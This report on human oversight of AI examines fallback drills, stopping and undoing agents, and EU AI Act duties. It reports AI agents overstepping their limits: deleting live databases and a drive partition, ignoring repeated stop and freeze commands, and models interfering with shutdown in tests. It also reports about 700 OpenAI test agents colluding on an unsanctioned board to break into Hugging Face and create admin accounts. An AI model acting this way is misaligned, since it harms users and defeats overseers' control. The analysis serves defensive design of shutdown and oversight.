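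The Polish situation is more relevant to a fallback. If the AI fails, the doctor who takes over may have been using it the day before, and the patient can't wait for old habits to return. Sánchez classes the Polish finding as a "signal", a result from a single study or a weak design that needs further testing, and that seems right. The evidence that experienced doctors permanently lose skill is weak. A temporary dip is more plausible, but the evidence for it is still one study with a large change in caseload. A randomised trial in which doctors alternate between periods with and without AI could settle much of this.

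### Does overseeing AI agents make people worse at it?

*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that the same problem undermines human oversight of AI agents, and that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent works faster than anyone can follow and repeatedly asks for approval, so the person supervising it tires and begins to approve without looking closely. The agent also does the work that used to keep that person's knowledge fresh. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described it as an irony of automation that the more a machine does, the less prepared its operator is for the rare cases in which it fails.

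The agent could also get worse, because developers often train AI systems on signs of users' approval. If tired people approve whatever is confident and easy to skim, training will reward confident summaries that leave out the difficulties. The next version would then be harder to oversee, and people would check its work even less closely.

The evidence for this argument is uneven, but the part about attention has some direct support from research on people using AI agents. Mitchell and colleagues cite research in which experienced programmers treated a coding agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Programmers have also described the work of approval as dull and tiring. These findings show that people take shortcuts, which is close to automation bias, but they don't show that people have lost the ability to do better.

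Most of the evidence for lost ability comes from other settings, including older automation, medicine and chatbots. One study Mitchell and colleagues cite found reduced brain connectivity in people who used a language model to write essays, but that is weak evidence about whether a programmer can still find a bug after a year of supervising agents. To find out, researchers would have to test the same people's unaided work before and after months of oversight, as the Norwegian trial did with endoscopists. The training loop is a reasonable prediction, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential".

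They also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. A search engine returns pages for a person to judge, they reply, whereas an agent takes actions that a person must follow and authorise as they happen. That is a good reason to expect slower adaptation. But people may also adapt by giving up skills they don't need on an ordinary day, and they will need those skills when they have to take over from an agent.

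Several of their remedies target automation bias. An overseer can write down a decision before seeing the agent's, which makes the overseer less likely to drift into agreement. The agent can present a finished unit of work for review instead of interrupting at every step. The company can also plant known errors in the agent's output and count how many the overseer catches. If someone caught 18 of 20 planted errors in January and only 12 of 20 in June, the company would have good reason to order a break or retraining without waiting for an accident.

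Planted errors would not show whether the overseer could do the work alone. For that, Mitchell and colleagues recommend that people regularly do the underlying task without AI. They also propose enforced breaks, rotation between tasks, and an end to productivity targets that reward quick approval.

These remedies have drawbacks. Measuring how long people spend on each review is a form of workplace surveillance, and an employer could use the data to judge workers' performance. Users may also dislike designs that slow them down. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* is a position paper, so it argues for these measures but does not test how well they work together.

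### Three days without AI

Another proposal from an internet forum extends unaided practice to a whole institution. The test is whether the institution could run without AI for 72 hours, under stress, this week. The author contrasts real fallback, which staff have rehearsed, with fake fallback, which exists only in slides and risk registers.

The proposal uses a chemical plant as its example. Console operators could switch the AI off, or reduce it to giving advice, without waiting for a distant AI team. They could do this when the AI's data look wrong, when the plant nears a safety limit, or when something seems off. The shift supervisor would decide how long to leave it off. Engineers would then find the cause of the fault. When the AI returned, it would only give advice at first, while people ran the plant and compared its suggestions with their own decisions.

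The drill would measure how long staff need to bring the plant under stable manual control, how many errors they make without AI, and what share of them have ever taken part in such an exercise. The author suggests 30 minutes as a possible target for regaining stable control. In an exercise the author imagines, staff expect to stabilise a distillation column within 15 to 30 minutes but need much longer. One junior operator has never run the column without the AI and has only seen it done in training slides. Because the exercise is imagined, it isn't evidence that real plants would fail. The author notes that nobody has yet measured across the industry whether AI erodes operators' skills.

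Chemical plants are a comparatively safe place for this drill because they have separate emergency systems that can shut equipment down within seconds, without AI. If staff struggle, the plant can stop and lose some production. A hospital can't stop in the same way because its patients still need beds.

A three-day drill can reveal problems that build up too slowly for a shorter one to catch. Suppose a hospital accepts that up to 5 per cent of patients may wait more than four hours for a bed while the scheduler is off. On the first day of the drill, 3 per cent wait that long, so the hospital would pass a one-day drill. The share rises to 6 per cent on the second day and 11 per cent on the third, because delayed patients accumulate and the few nurses who know how to assign beds by hand are exhausted.

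The forum post does not estimate the cost of a drill, which would vary a lot. Three days contain nine eight-hour shifts, so two extra nurses on each shift would work 144 hours in total, a small expense for a large hospital. The greater harm may be losing the AI's benefits during the drill. If a clinic does 60 colonoscopies in three days and AI raises detection by 8 percentage points, about five patients would go home with adenomas that the AI would have helped to find. A clinic could avoid most of this harm by keeping the AI running out of the doctor's sight and having a colleague check its marks before the examination ends. The doctor would still have to search unaided, but knowing that someone was there to catch mistakes would remove some of the stress the drill is meant to include.

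Hospitals already rehearse for computer failures, typically by switching to paper forms and backup copies of patients' records. These drills are a good foundation, but they mainly test whether staff can get and record information without the usual computers, while doctors still make the diagnoses. When an AI system has been making the decisions, someone also has to know how to make them without it. Hospitals could fairly easily add practice at this to their existing drills by turning off the bed scheduler along with the records system.

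Pilots' manual-flying practice is closer to the 72-hour test because it exercises the skill itself. After Air France 447, the BEA recommended mandatory, regular exercises in manual handling, including stalls at high altitude. It also found that simulator sessions followed scenarios the crews more or less expected, so they never experienced the shock of a real failure. An announced AI-off drill has the same weakness. If everyone knows the scheduler will be switched off at nine on Monday, the best nurses will be on duty with up-to-date bed lists.

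A more realistic drill would start without warning on an ordinary shift and corrupt some of the information. The hospital might tell staff that the scheduler is off and that a third of the entries on its last bed list are wrong. Such a drill is riskier, so it makes sense to begin with one ward or a simulation, and to let a supervisor call it off.

If the hospital fails, it can train more nurses, or have the scheduler assign fewer beds so that staff stay in practice. It can also plan for a fallback that does less. If it finds that staff can place only 60 per cent of its usual patients by hand, it can decide in advance which operations to postpone during an outage.

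## Software agents: pausing, taking over and undoing

Somebody supervising a software agent may have only seconds to find out what is going on, while a nurse who takes over from a bed scheduler has at least a few minutes. A coding agent in the program Cursor, working on a routine task in a test system, deleted the live database of a company called PocketOS, along with its backups, in about nine seconds. According to Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf*, the agent used an access key that was meant for managing web domains but also allowed the deletion of live data.

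Nobody could have read and understood that command in time to stop it. The company could have prevented the loss only beforehand, by limiting the key's permissions or by keeping a backup that the agent couldn't reach. Slower mistakes leave time to step in, but stopping an agent partway through a task leaves unfinished work that someone has to deal with.

### What a stop reaches

A language model only produces text. It becomes an agent when other software, called the harness, turns some of that text into commands and feeds the results back to the model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a framework written for the Australian government, describes this as a loop in which the agent plans a step, acts with one of its tools, observes the outcome and repeats. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) distinguishes the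 model, the harness and the environment in which the commands take effect. The distinction is useful here because stopping one of them may leave the others running.

Suppose a company uses an agent to move 10,000 customer records to a new database and email each customer a new login link. An employee who wants to stop the agent has several options.

| What the employee does | What stops | What may carry on |
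|---|---|---|
| Halts the model's text generation | New decisions | Commands already sent, such as a script that is moving 500 records |
| Blocks the email tool | New emails | The move itself, so customers lose their old login and never hear about the new one |
| Revokes the agent's credentials | New access to the databases | Sessions that are already open, and any access through a key nobody remembered |
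| Takes over the screen | The agent's own clicks and typing | Scripts and sub-agents in the background |
| Stops the main agent | The main agent | Sub-agents it has started |

Revoking credentials is the most dependable of these if the agent is ignoring instructions, because the database rejects its commands whatever the model produces. But the agent then can't finish moving a record or put it back, so the company needs a person or a separate recovery program with its own access.

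### Halfway through moving customer records

For each customer, the agent first copies the record to the new database, which starts billing the customer. It then deletes the old record, which ends the old billing, and sends the email. The agent has finished 6,000 customers and copied record 6,001, but not yet deleted the old version, when an employee notices that many new records contain the wrong postal address.

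If the agent aborts at once, customer 6,001 is in both databases and will pay twice next month. That is easy to fix by hand, provided a log shows where the agent stopped. If the agent had deleted the old record before creating the new one, an abort between the two steps could have lost the customer's record. The company can therefore make aborts safer by ordering the steps so that an interruption leaves a duplicate record instead of a missing one.

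If the agent finishes the step, it deletes the old record, sends the email and then halts. This takes a few seconds and leaves every customer in exactly one database. But if each step is a batch of 500 records, the agent could add almost 500 more wrong addresses before it halts. Finishing is also the wrong choice if the step itself does the damage, for example if the agent is copying the records to a stranger's server.

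Neither choice helps the 6,000 customers who already have wrong addresses. To return them to the old database, the company needs compensating actions, which are new actions that cancel the effects of earlier ones, as a refund cancels a payment. A recovery program would recreate each old record, delete the new one and send the customer another email. At one second per customer, this would take 100 minutes. Employees doing it by hand, at two minutes per customer, would need 200 hours.

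Compensation also can't restore everything to how it was. The first email stays in the customer's inbox, and the company can only send a second one asking the customer to ignore it. Suppose 300 customers have changed their payment details in the new database since the move. Restoring their old records would erase those changes, so someone has to decide which version of each field to keep. The recovery program may also fail partway through, leaving the company with two half-finished jobs to sort out.

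An agent's actions cannot always be undone. Wang and colleagues describe how Google's Antigravity agent, which was supposed to clear one project's temporary files, deleted a whole drive partition instead. Its command bypassed the recycle bin, and attempts to recover the files largely failed. Another agent, testing what a gym's booking system would let it do, removed a stranger from a waiting list and could not restore their place.

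Wang and colleagues conclude that nobody can add an undo button afterwards, because reversal depends on what the original action left intact. The company could therefore bar the agent from deleting anything. The agent would mark each old record as inactive, which would also end the old billing, and an employee would delete the inactive records a month later. Reversing the move would then take much less work, and a faulty agent could do much less harm.

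An action is hardest to reverse when it affects another organisation. If the agent has already sent the addresses to a mailing firm, the company can only ask the firm to delete them. Reid and colleagues write that in such cases "recourse runs at human or legal speed". They suggest cancellation windows, periods in which either side can withdraw before a commitment becomes binding. An hour's window on an order of 6,000 letters would do little harm, but the same window would be useless for an agent that trades shares.

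The best choice depends on where the fault is. Finishing the step is a sensible default if steps are small and reversible. Aborting is better when data are leaving the company or being lost. Reversal can usually wait until a person has looked at what happened, since a hasty reversal may do more damage than the original mistake. The company has to choose between aborting and finishing for each tool before the agent starts, because the employee who presses the button won't have time to think about it.

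When the agent is handed back the work, it should first read both databases as they now are. If it resumes from its conversation alone, it may copy customer 6,001 again or overwrite addresses that the employee has corrected. Zhu and Cai distinguish an agent's conversation from its resumable record of a task and its lasting authority, although people call all three persistence.

### Interrupting an agent and taking over from it

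*On the Regulatory Potential of User Interfaces for AI Agent Governance* (Feng, Kim and colleagues, 2025) proposes that regulators set rules for the interfaces through which people use agents. The law already does this for other software; several countries, for example, require an unsubscribe button in marketing emails. The researchers examined 22 publicly available agent systems from research papers, commercial products and open-source projects, and identified six design patterns that a regulator could require.

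One of these patterns is control transfer, which is either an interruption (a pause or a stop) or a takeover. In OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses websites, the user can take control of the environment the agent is working in. In Cocoa, a research system, the user can take over individual steps of the agent's workflow.

A product that only lets the employee interrupt the agent has a kill switch but no fallback. Interrupting the record move leaves 4,000 customers' records unmoved. If the employee can also take over, he or she can move the next customer's record by hand, see where the wrong address comes from and perhaps carry on without the agent.

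Feng and colleagues note that both controls also depend on how the system treats actions in progress, and leave open whether it should abort, finish the current step or roll back. The record move suggests that a regulator could not pick one approach for all agents. The regulator could still require developers to document which approach their product uses.

Users want a pause button, which gives developers a reason to provide one even without regulation. Feng and colleagues accept that such incentives exist but worry that developers may later remove a control for convenience or under market pressure. They would have regulators start with the features developers have least reason to build. By that reasoning, the button itself may be a low priority. Regulators would do better to address what happens to a half-moved record when someone presses it, because customers can't see this when they choose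 a product.

A rule about screens is also easy to satisfy without achieving much. Zhu and Cai warn against treating an available takeover button as proof of effective control. Feng and colleagues catalogued the controls in the 22 systems without measuring how well they worked, but recommend that independent evaluators check whether required controls behave as expected. In a fairly simple test, an evaluator could press stop at random moments while the agent moves 1,000 invented records between two databases, then count how many records end up in both or in neither.

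People can step in before anything goes wrong. The guidance on AI agents that experts from 13 countries drew up in Singapore in 2026 recommends that people make decisions at defined points, chosen according to how risky, reversible and sensitive an action is. They can approve some actions beforehand, monitor others as they happen and review the rest in batches. As the agent proves reliable, the company can require fewer approvals.

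When moving the customer records, the agent might pause after the first 20 and wait for an employee to compare the old and new versions. If the addresses were wrong from the start, the employee would have 20 records to repair instead of 6,000. The agent might also pause before permanently deleting anything. Asking the employee to approve every record would be much worse, because 10,000 approvals at ten seconds each take nearly 28 hours, and the employee would probably stop reading them long before the end.

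Reid and colleagues suggest capping each reviewer's workload and slowing the agents down when the workload exceeds the cap. They also want reviewers to be able to stop an agent, revoke its tools, roll back its actions or switch to manual work. Without these controls, a reviewer who spots the wrong addresses can refuse the next batch but can't do anything about the one already running.

### Regaining control from outside

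Wang and colleagues provide the broadest evidence on what happens when people try to stop an agent. They searched 3,754 records in the AI Incident Database and AIAAIC, a similar public collection, and found 950 candidates after removing duplicates. They then excluded cases that involved no real agent, caused no actual harm or did not arise between an agent and the people dealing with it. They sorted the remaining 695 incidents into 12 kinds of failure, and an incident could belong to more than one.

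Four of the 12 kinds concern stopping and repair:

| Kind of failure | Incidents | Of these, with a highly autonomous agent |
|---|---|---|
| The user cannot easily pause, redirect or constrain the agent | 81 | 36 |
| The failure is visible, but there is no time to act | 60 | 54 |
| An attempt to stop the agent or hand over to a person fails | 42 | 17 |
| Nobody can undo or properly repair the harm | 42 | 20 |

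An agent counted as highly autonomous if it took the lead and people only delegated, approved or observed. Such agents account for 242 of the 695 incidents. People had too little time to act in 22 per cent of those incidents and in about 1 per cent of the rest. Wang and colleagues draw no conclusion from differences like this, because the collection contains only incidents that became public. Still, the difference is in the expected direction, since an agent that does more between check-ins gives people fewer chances to catch a mistake.

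Their most important finding for switch design is that users who regained control generally did so from outside the interface they had been using to direct the agent. A director of alignment research at Meta watched an agent built with OpenClaw delete her emails. She told it several times from her phone to stop, but it kept going until she reached her computer and ended the program directly. By then it had irreversibly deleted more than 200 emails. In Germany, an Amazon Alexa speaker began playing loud music at two in the morning while its owner was out. He could not stop it from his phone, and it kept playing until police entered the flat and unplugged it.

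In the email case, the stop command went through the same channel as every other instruction. Wang and colleagues explain that a prohibition typed into a prompt is a request that the agent weighs against others. For the same reason, an agent may not obey a freeze on changes. An agent from the company Replit deleted a live database even though the user had repeatedly told it not to change anything.

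In tests, some models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, so a switch must work without the agent's cooperation. Ending the agent's program or revoking its database access meets this condition if the agent cannot reverse it. Typing "stop" relies on the agent to comply, but it is worth trying first because it often has no downside.

Wang and colleagues do not count how often users regained control from outside, and they support the point with only a handful of cases. Like Perez's cases, theirs come from public reports, which rarely cover a stop that worked. The incidents are therefore good evidence that stop commands can fail, but little evidence of how often they do. The list of 12 kinds is better supported. The researchers checked 280 records that their search had passed over and found 23 that belonged in the collection. This suggests that the collection lacks more than 200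 others, but all 23 fitted the existing kinds.

### Agents that start other agents

A main agent may divide the record move among sub-agents. If it starts five and each of them starts five more, 31 agents are running. Ending the main agent's program stops only that agent, and the other 30 may carry on unsupervised.

Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which a main agent that is shutting down signals its sub-agents to shut down too, and they pass the signal on to any agents below them. But if one agent has crashed, the agents below it won't receive the signal. It would be safer for the platform running the agents to keep its own list of them and stop each one directly. Before doing so, the platform should block new agents from starting, since a main agent that loses a sub-agent may start another.

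As a backup, Reid and colleagues propose limiting how long an agent can run, so that one left without a supervisor eventually stops by itself. If each sub-agent moves 40 records a minute and has a 15-minute limit, a forgotten one can move at most 600 records. A two-minute limit would reduce this to 80, but long jobs would need constant extensions. These should be granted from outside the agent, because an agent that can extend its own limit is effectively unlimited.

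They also propose caps on the number of sub-agents, how often they can call other services and the resources they use. These caps reduce the damage from agents that the shutdown missed, but don't stop them. All of this works best when a single organisation runs every agent. If one of the company's agents has passed part of the job to another firm's agent, the company can send a shutdown signal but can't enforce it.

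### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, during internal tests of their hacking abilities. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and about 700 of them took part in the attack. The break-in later prompted bills on government-ordered AI shutdowns.

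OpenAI has published a technical report with a detailed timeline. The table shows who noticed the agents' behaviour at each stage and what they stopped.

| Date | Who noticed | What they stopped |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | An OpenAI security monitor raised an alert, and staff investigated | Nothing |
| July 5 | OpenAI staff, after the agents' activity had brought down an internal software service | The service and the agents' credentials, but testing resumed on July 7 |
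| By July 16 | Hugging Face | The activity on its own systems |
| July 19 | An OpenAI security monitor, at 12:03 UTC | The test runs, starting at 17:37 |
| July 20 to 29 | OpenAI staff | All new runs of the test, then the models involved |

The alert on June 27 came two weeks before the break-in, which lasted from July 11 to 13. Staff traced the activity to a hacking test, and the people on call advised that the run did not need to stop. They may have found it hard to recognise a problem because behaviour that would be alarming elsewhere can look normal in a hacking test. OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have triggered an earlier response.

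The decision to resume on July 7 was a failed handback. OpenAI had taken the damaged service offline, rebuilt it and blocked the weaknesses it had found. But less than 47 hours after the rebuilt service came online, the agents used a different, previously unknown weakness in it to reach the internet. The leaders responsible for incident response also did not yet understand the significance of the message board. The restart would have passed a check that the known weaknesses were blocked, so a better check would also have covered why the agents were looking for weaknesses and whether they would do so again.

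It is not clear what ended the attack. METR found that it wound down after many agents' runs ended early on July 12, but does not know why those runs ended. OpenAI's list of key events includes no deliberate halt between July 7 and July 19. OpenAI said in its first public statement that Hugging Face had detected and stopped the activity on its own systems before the two companies' teams made contact. Hugging Face thus seems to have acted on the attack before OpenAI, which was running the agents, knew about it.

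Even on July 19, staff took more than five and a half hours after the alert to begin ending the runs. During that time the agents extended their access to OpenAI's own systems, and one of them completed its assigned challenge three minutes before the first run was stopped. Ending the runs didn't undo what the agents had set up, so staff also had to remove 22 administrator accounts that the agents had created and disable 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages. Staff reported the affected family of models shut down by July 23, but they had missed one version, which they found still running and shut down on July 29.

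METR did not examine OpenAI's response or confirm the company's report, so OpenAI is the only source for these response times. They are more believable because they don't make the company look good.

June 27 was a Saturday, July 5 and 19 were Sundays, and the break-in began on a Saturday. These dates are too few to prove that weekend staffing caused the delays, but the pattern is worth taking seriously. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) says the company has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

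OpenAI is working on a system that ends a test automatically if staff do not respond to an alert within a short time. This default is sensible for a test because nobody depends on the result and the company can run it again. The same rule would be dangerous for a hospital's bed scheduler because patients would be waiting for beds. The rule also would not have ended the run on June 27, because staff responded and decided to let it continue.

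Other planned changes deal more directly with that mistake. OpenAI is defining which kinds of behaviour must be escalated, and who may pause a test, end it or approve restarting it. It is also building a tool to find and halt tests across the company. OpenAI estimates that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. Staff would have had enough time to act, but the alert would have helped only if they had judged it differently from the one in June.

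### Mistakes found after the agent has finished

People notice some of an agent's mistakes only after it has finished the action, when it is too late to stop it. Suppose a company tests an agent with live internet access, and the agent submits a false tip to a real police website, but nobody at the company notices for two months.

A stop button is useless by then because the agent finished long ago. The company can only tell the police that the tip was false. If the tip was convincing, detectives may have spent those two months investigating an innocent person, and nobody at the company would have known to warn them.

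The company can prevent a repeat by cutting off live internet access in its tests. The agent would keep running and could still write code or answer questions, but it couldn't send anything to a real website. OpenAI took a similar step on July 20, when it at first denied outbound network access to every workload in the research environment its agents had used. Cutting off access suits this kind of problem because nobody has to predict which website an agent will misuse next or notice the misuse within seconds.

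Tests without the internet reveal less about how an agent behaves on real websites, where mistakes such as sending a false tip do harm. Simulated websites could serve as a fallback for some tests. A false tip would then arrive on a test server, where researchers could find it the same day.

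## The EU AI Act's human-oversight duties

OpenAI decided for itself how its staff could halt a test and which alerts they had to act on. EU law will soon limit that choice for some uses of AI. Under the EU AI Act of 2024, the provider of a "high-risk" system must build it so that people can oversee and stop it, and the deployer must give those people the authority to do so. Neither has a general duty to arrange for a person or another system to take over the work once the system is stopped.

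### Which systems are high-risk

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain the two ways a system can count as high-risk. First, it can be a product that EU safety law already covers, such as a medical device, or a safety component of one, if an outside body must assess the product. Second, its intended use can be listed in Annex III of the Act. The list covers eight areas, which the law firm Cooley says include employment, education, law enforcement, credit and critical infrastructure.

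These tests give uneven results for some familiar systems.

| System | Does Article 14, on human oversight, apply? |
|---|---|
| Tool that ranks job applicants | Yes, because hiring is on the list |
| Bank's model for personal loans | Yes, because credit is on the list |
| Bank's model for detecting fraud | No, because the list excludes fraud detection |
| AI that marks growths during a colonoscopy | Yes, as a medical device that an outside body must assess |
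| Hospital bed scheduler | Probably not, although the list includes the triage of emergency patients |
| Automated car | Not directly, because vehicle law governs it |
| Trading algorithm | No, but separate EU rules require a kill functionality |

For critical infrastructure, such as the electricity supply, the list covers only safety components. A 2026 amendment narrowed that term to exclude AI that only saves energy or improves convenience, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

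A provider can also decide that its system is exempt because it performs only a narrow procedural task, such as sorting applications by date. Cooley notes that the provider must still register such a system in an EU database. Systems that profile people never qualify for the exemption, so a tool that ranks applicants remains high-risk.

AI agents are harder to classify because one agent can do many jobs. Gardhouse and colleagues explain that, under the draft guidelines, a general-purpose system counts as high-risk unless its provider excludes high-risk uses throughout its instructions, contracts and terms of service. A disclaimer isn't enough if the same documents suggest that customers could easily use the agent to screen job applicants.

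### When the duties start

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for systems on the Annex III list and a year later for systems in products. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment published in the Official Journal of the European Union, moved these dates to December 2, 2027 and August 2, 2028. Lawmakers said they did this because technical standards, guidance and national authorities were all running late. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) notes that other parts of the Act, including its rules for general-purpose models, kept their original dates.

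The high-risk rules don't apply to systems sold before December 2, 2027 unless their design later changes significantly. A provider that sells even one copy of a recruitment tool before that date can keep selling the same model to new customers without meeting the rules. Systems meant for public authorities are an exception and must comply by August 2, 2030 even if they haven't changed.

This exemption gives providers a reason to leave an old design alone. A company that replaces the language model inside its product every few months would probably lose the exemption quickly, while the provider of a simple scoring model that rarely changes could keep it for a decade.

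The amendment also removed machinery from the direct scope of Article 14. The Commission must instead add requirements that reflect Article 14 to the EU's machinery law, to apply by August 2, 2028. The list of provisions to carry over omits Article 26, which contains the deployer's duties. A factory may therefore buy an AI-controlled press with a stop control and have no duty under the AI rules to assign a competent person to oversee it, though ordinary workplace-safety law would still apply.

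Official guidance is incomplete too. The Commission was due to publish guidelines on classification in February 2026 but published only a draft, in May. The newsletter EU AI Regulation Decoded reported that the final version was scheduled for the end of the year. *High Risk AI System Guidance Published* (Bollard, King and colleagues, 2026) notes that the draft covers only whether a system is high-risk, and that guidance on how to comply will follow. The amended Act requires the Commission to issue guidelines on Articles 14, 15 and 26 but sets no deadline, so for now providers have to interpret some vague wording themselves.

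### What the provider has to supply

The European Commission's *Article 14*, an online edition that includes the 2026 changes, begins by requiring providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while the systems are in use. The oversight measures must match each system's risks, level of autonomy and context of use.

The provider can build oversight measures into the system, where technically feasible, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or both. For example, a recruitment tool might block each rejection until a recruiter has opened the application. The provider might also use the manual to instruct the employer to have someone reread every tenth rejected application. Writing that instruction takes the provider almost no effort, but it protects applicants only if the employer follows it.

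Paragraph 4 lists five things that the system must enable its overseers to do.

| Point | What the overseer must be able to do | Example for a recruiter |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults | Notices that scores for one job are much lower than usual |
| (b) | Remain aware of the tendency to rely on it too much | Reads an application before looking at its score |
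| (c) | Interpret its output correctly | Knows that a score of 80 is not an 80 per cent chance of doing the job well |
| (d) | Decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output | Moves a rejected applicant to the interview list |
| (e) | Intervene in its operation, or halt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure | Stops all scoring |

All five requirements apply only "as appropriate and proportionate". A tool that scores a single application each time a recruiter clicks on it hardly needs a stop button, because the recruiter can stop clicking. But the provider is the first to judge what is proportionate, and it has an interest in favouring the cheaper design.

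Point (b) may achieve the least. It covers awareness of automation bias, but wrong advice has misled even doctors trained in AI literacy.

### Overriding an output and halting the system

Under point (d), the recruiter can change the outcome for one applicant while the tool goes on scoring the others, whereas point (e) allows the recruiter to stop the tool from scoring anyone. An employer needs both powers. If the tool marks down everyone with a gap in employment, a recruiter who can't stop it has to correct hundreds of scores one at a time while it produces more. Without the power to override individual scores, the recruiter would have to shut down the whole process to help one applicant.

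Point (d) also lets the overseer decide not to use the system in a particular situation. A recruiter could use this power to fill one vacancy by reading every application personally. That is close to a takeover, although the Act does not use the word. The power to reverse an output does not extend to the output's effects. The recruiter can change a rejection to an invitation, but the applicant may have taken another job by then.

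Point (e) allows a person either to "intervene" in the system's operation or to interrupt it in a way that lets it "come to a halt in a safe state". The Act defines neither "intervene" nor "safe state".

Intervening presumably means something other than halting, or the word would be redundant. It could include limiting the tool to ten applications an hour, withdrawing its permission to send emails, switching to an earlier version, or passing the scoring to a person, so a transfer of control fits the wording. But the text lists intervention and interruption as alternatives, so a provider that supplies only a stop button seems to comply. A provider that does offer a takeover has no specific duty to set how much warning the person gets or how control returns, though the UN's rules for automated cars cover both.

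The phrase "safe state" describes the condition of the AI system, which may differ from the condition of whatever depends on it. Suppose an AI system protects a regional power grid by moving load away from overheating lines. If someone halts it during a heatwave, the lines keep getting hotter. A sensible reading would also cover the state of the grid, because Article 14 aims to reduce risks to health and safety. Even under that reading, the provider may not know what condition the customer's grid will be in when someone presses the button.

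### Two people to confirm a match

Article 14 is much more exact about remote biometric identification, such as comparing faces on a street camera with a database to identify people. The deployer may not act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately confirmed it. The rule therefore specifies when people must step in, how many are needed, and the default, which is not to act on the match.

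Suppose a system produces 200 false matches a year and a careful checker misses one in ten. One checker would let 20 through, while two checkers whose mistakes are independent would let through 2. If the second checker sees the first one's answer and always agrees, 20 get through again, so the benefit depends heavily on the checks being done "separately". Even checkers who never speak to each other may make the same mistake if they are looking at the same blurred photograph.

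The rule requiring two checks has an exception for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum, where EU or national law considers the requirement disproportionate. The best argument for the exception is probably speed, since an officer looking for an armed suspect may have no second trained colleague nearby. But a false match can be especially harmful in these fields, where it may lead to an arrest or a refusal at the border. Because the exception is not automatic, its effect depends largely on how many countries pass laws that use it.

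The European Commission's *Article 26* also sets a rule for police who use an AI system to search for a suspect in recorded footage. They must ask a court or a similar authority for permission within 48 hours at the latest, except when they first identify a suspect from objective facts linked to the offence. If permission is refused, they must stop using the system immediately and delete the personal data linked to that use. The rule can omit a fallback because detectives can carry on with ordinary police work.

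### Backup plans and the deployer's duties

For most systems, the ability, authority and duty to stop the system come from different provisions. Article 14 gives the overseer the ability to stop it. Article 26 requires the deployer to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It also places the duty to stop on the deployer, not the individual overseer.

A deployer must suspend use of an AI system when it has reason to consider that using the system as instructed may create a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. It must also inform the market surveillance authority and either the provider or the distributor without undue delay.

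The words "without undue delay" clearly apply to informing the provider and the authority, but the text sets no separate time limit for suspending use. Banks and other financial institutions can fulfil the monitoring duty by following financial-services rules on internal governance. It is unclear whether this also covers the duty to suspend use, which is in the same paragraph as the monitoring duty.

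Article 15 of the AI Act comes closest to requiring a fallback. High-risk systems must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers "may" achieve this through redundancy, which "may" include backup or fail-safe plans, so a backup is one way to comply but is not required. National authorities could still encourage backups, and Spain's AI supervisory agency, AESIA, covers redundancy and backup plans in a section of its robustness guideline.

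### A recruitment tool that goes wrong

Suppose a retailer uses an AI tool to fill 40 jobs. By Wednesday evening, with interviews due to start the following Monday, the tool has scored 900 of 1,200 applications and automatically sent 400 rejections. A recruiter then notices that it has marked down almost everyone with a gap in employment, including many parents who stayed home with young children.

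| Question | What the Act settles | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Who is able to stop the tool? | The provider must enable the overseers to stop it, as far as appropriate and proportionate | Whether the same control also stops the rejection emails |
| Who may stop it? | The retailer must choose competent overseers with authority | Whether the recruiter can act alone or needs a manager's approval |
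| Who must stop it, and when? | The retailer, once it has reason to see a possible risk to fundamental rights | Which employee decides, how quickly, and on how much evidence |
| What takes over? | No required fallback | Who reads the 300 applications that have no score |
| What happens to finished work? | Overseers must be able to reverse outputs, and the retailer must keep the logs it controls for at least six months | Whether anyone reopens the 400 rejections |
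| When does the tool return? | No condition in Articles 14 or 26 | Who checks the repair and approves the restart |

The retailer can manage without a plan. Reading the 300 unscored applications and the 400 rejected ones at five minutes each would take about 58 hours, so four recruiters could finish on Thursday and Friday. If it has only one recruiter, the retailer can postpone the interviews, which is inconvenient but not dangerous.

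The grid operator doesn't have that option, because it can't control when a heatwave comes. It must suspend a risky system even if operating without it would be more dangerous than its faults. Electricity companies have emergency procedures under other laws, but Articles 14, 15 and 26 don't require anyone to check that those procedures would work without the AI.

The AI Act has good reason not to specify a fallback. It covers school exams, border checks and bank loans, so lawmakers could not say what should replace the AI in each, whereas the trading rules could require firms to cancel orders. But lawmakers could have required each deployer to choose and test a fallback, which is similar to the approach EU trading rules take to the kill functionality.

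The Act already requires some deployers of certain high-risk systems to write down, before they start using them, what they will do if the risks to fundamental rights materialise. This duty applies to public bodies, private providers of public services, and firms that assess credit or certain insurance risks. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that it leaves out many other uses with comparable effects. The retailer would be exempt as a private employer. The grid operator would be exempt whether it is public or private, because the duty does not cover critical infrastructure.

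South Korea's AI Basic Act is even less specific. It requires companies that develop or offer "high-impact" AI, which includes AI used in hiring and energy, to provide for human management and supervision. Unlike Article 14, the statute doesn't list the abilities a supervisor needs, and it has no counterpart to the European deployer's duty to suspend use. But the Korean duty took effect on January 22, 2026, almost two years ahead of the European one.

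### Whether overseers can do the job

Even a clear duty achieves little if people can't carry it out. Melanie Fink, a professor of European law, analyses Article 14 in a chapter of a 2026 commentary on the Act. The chapter groups the Act's requirements around the overseer's authority, understanding and working environment. Leiden University's *Human in the loop* (2026) summarises the chapter and a podcast in which Fink discusses her research.

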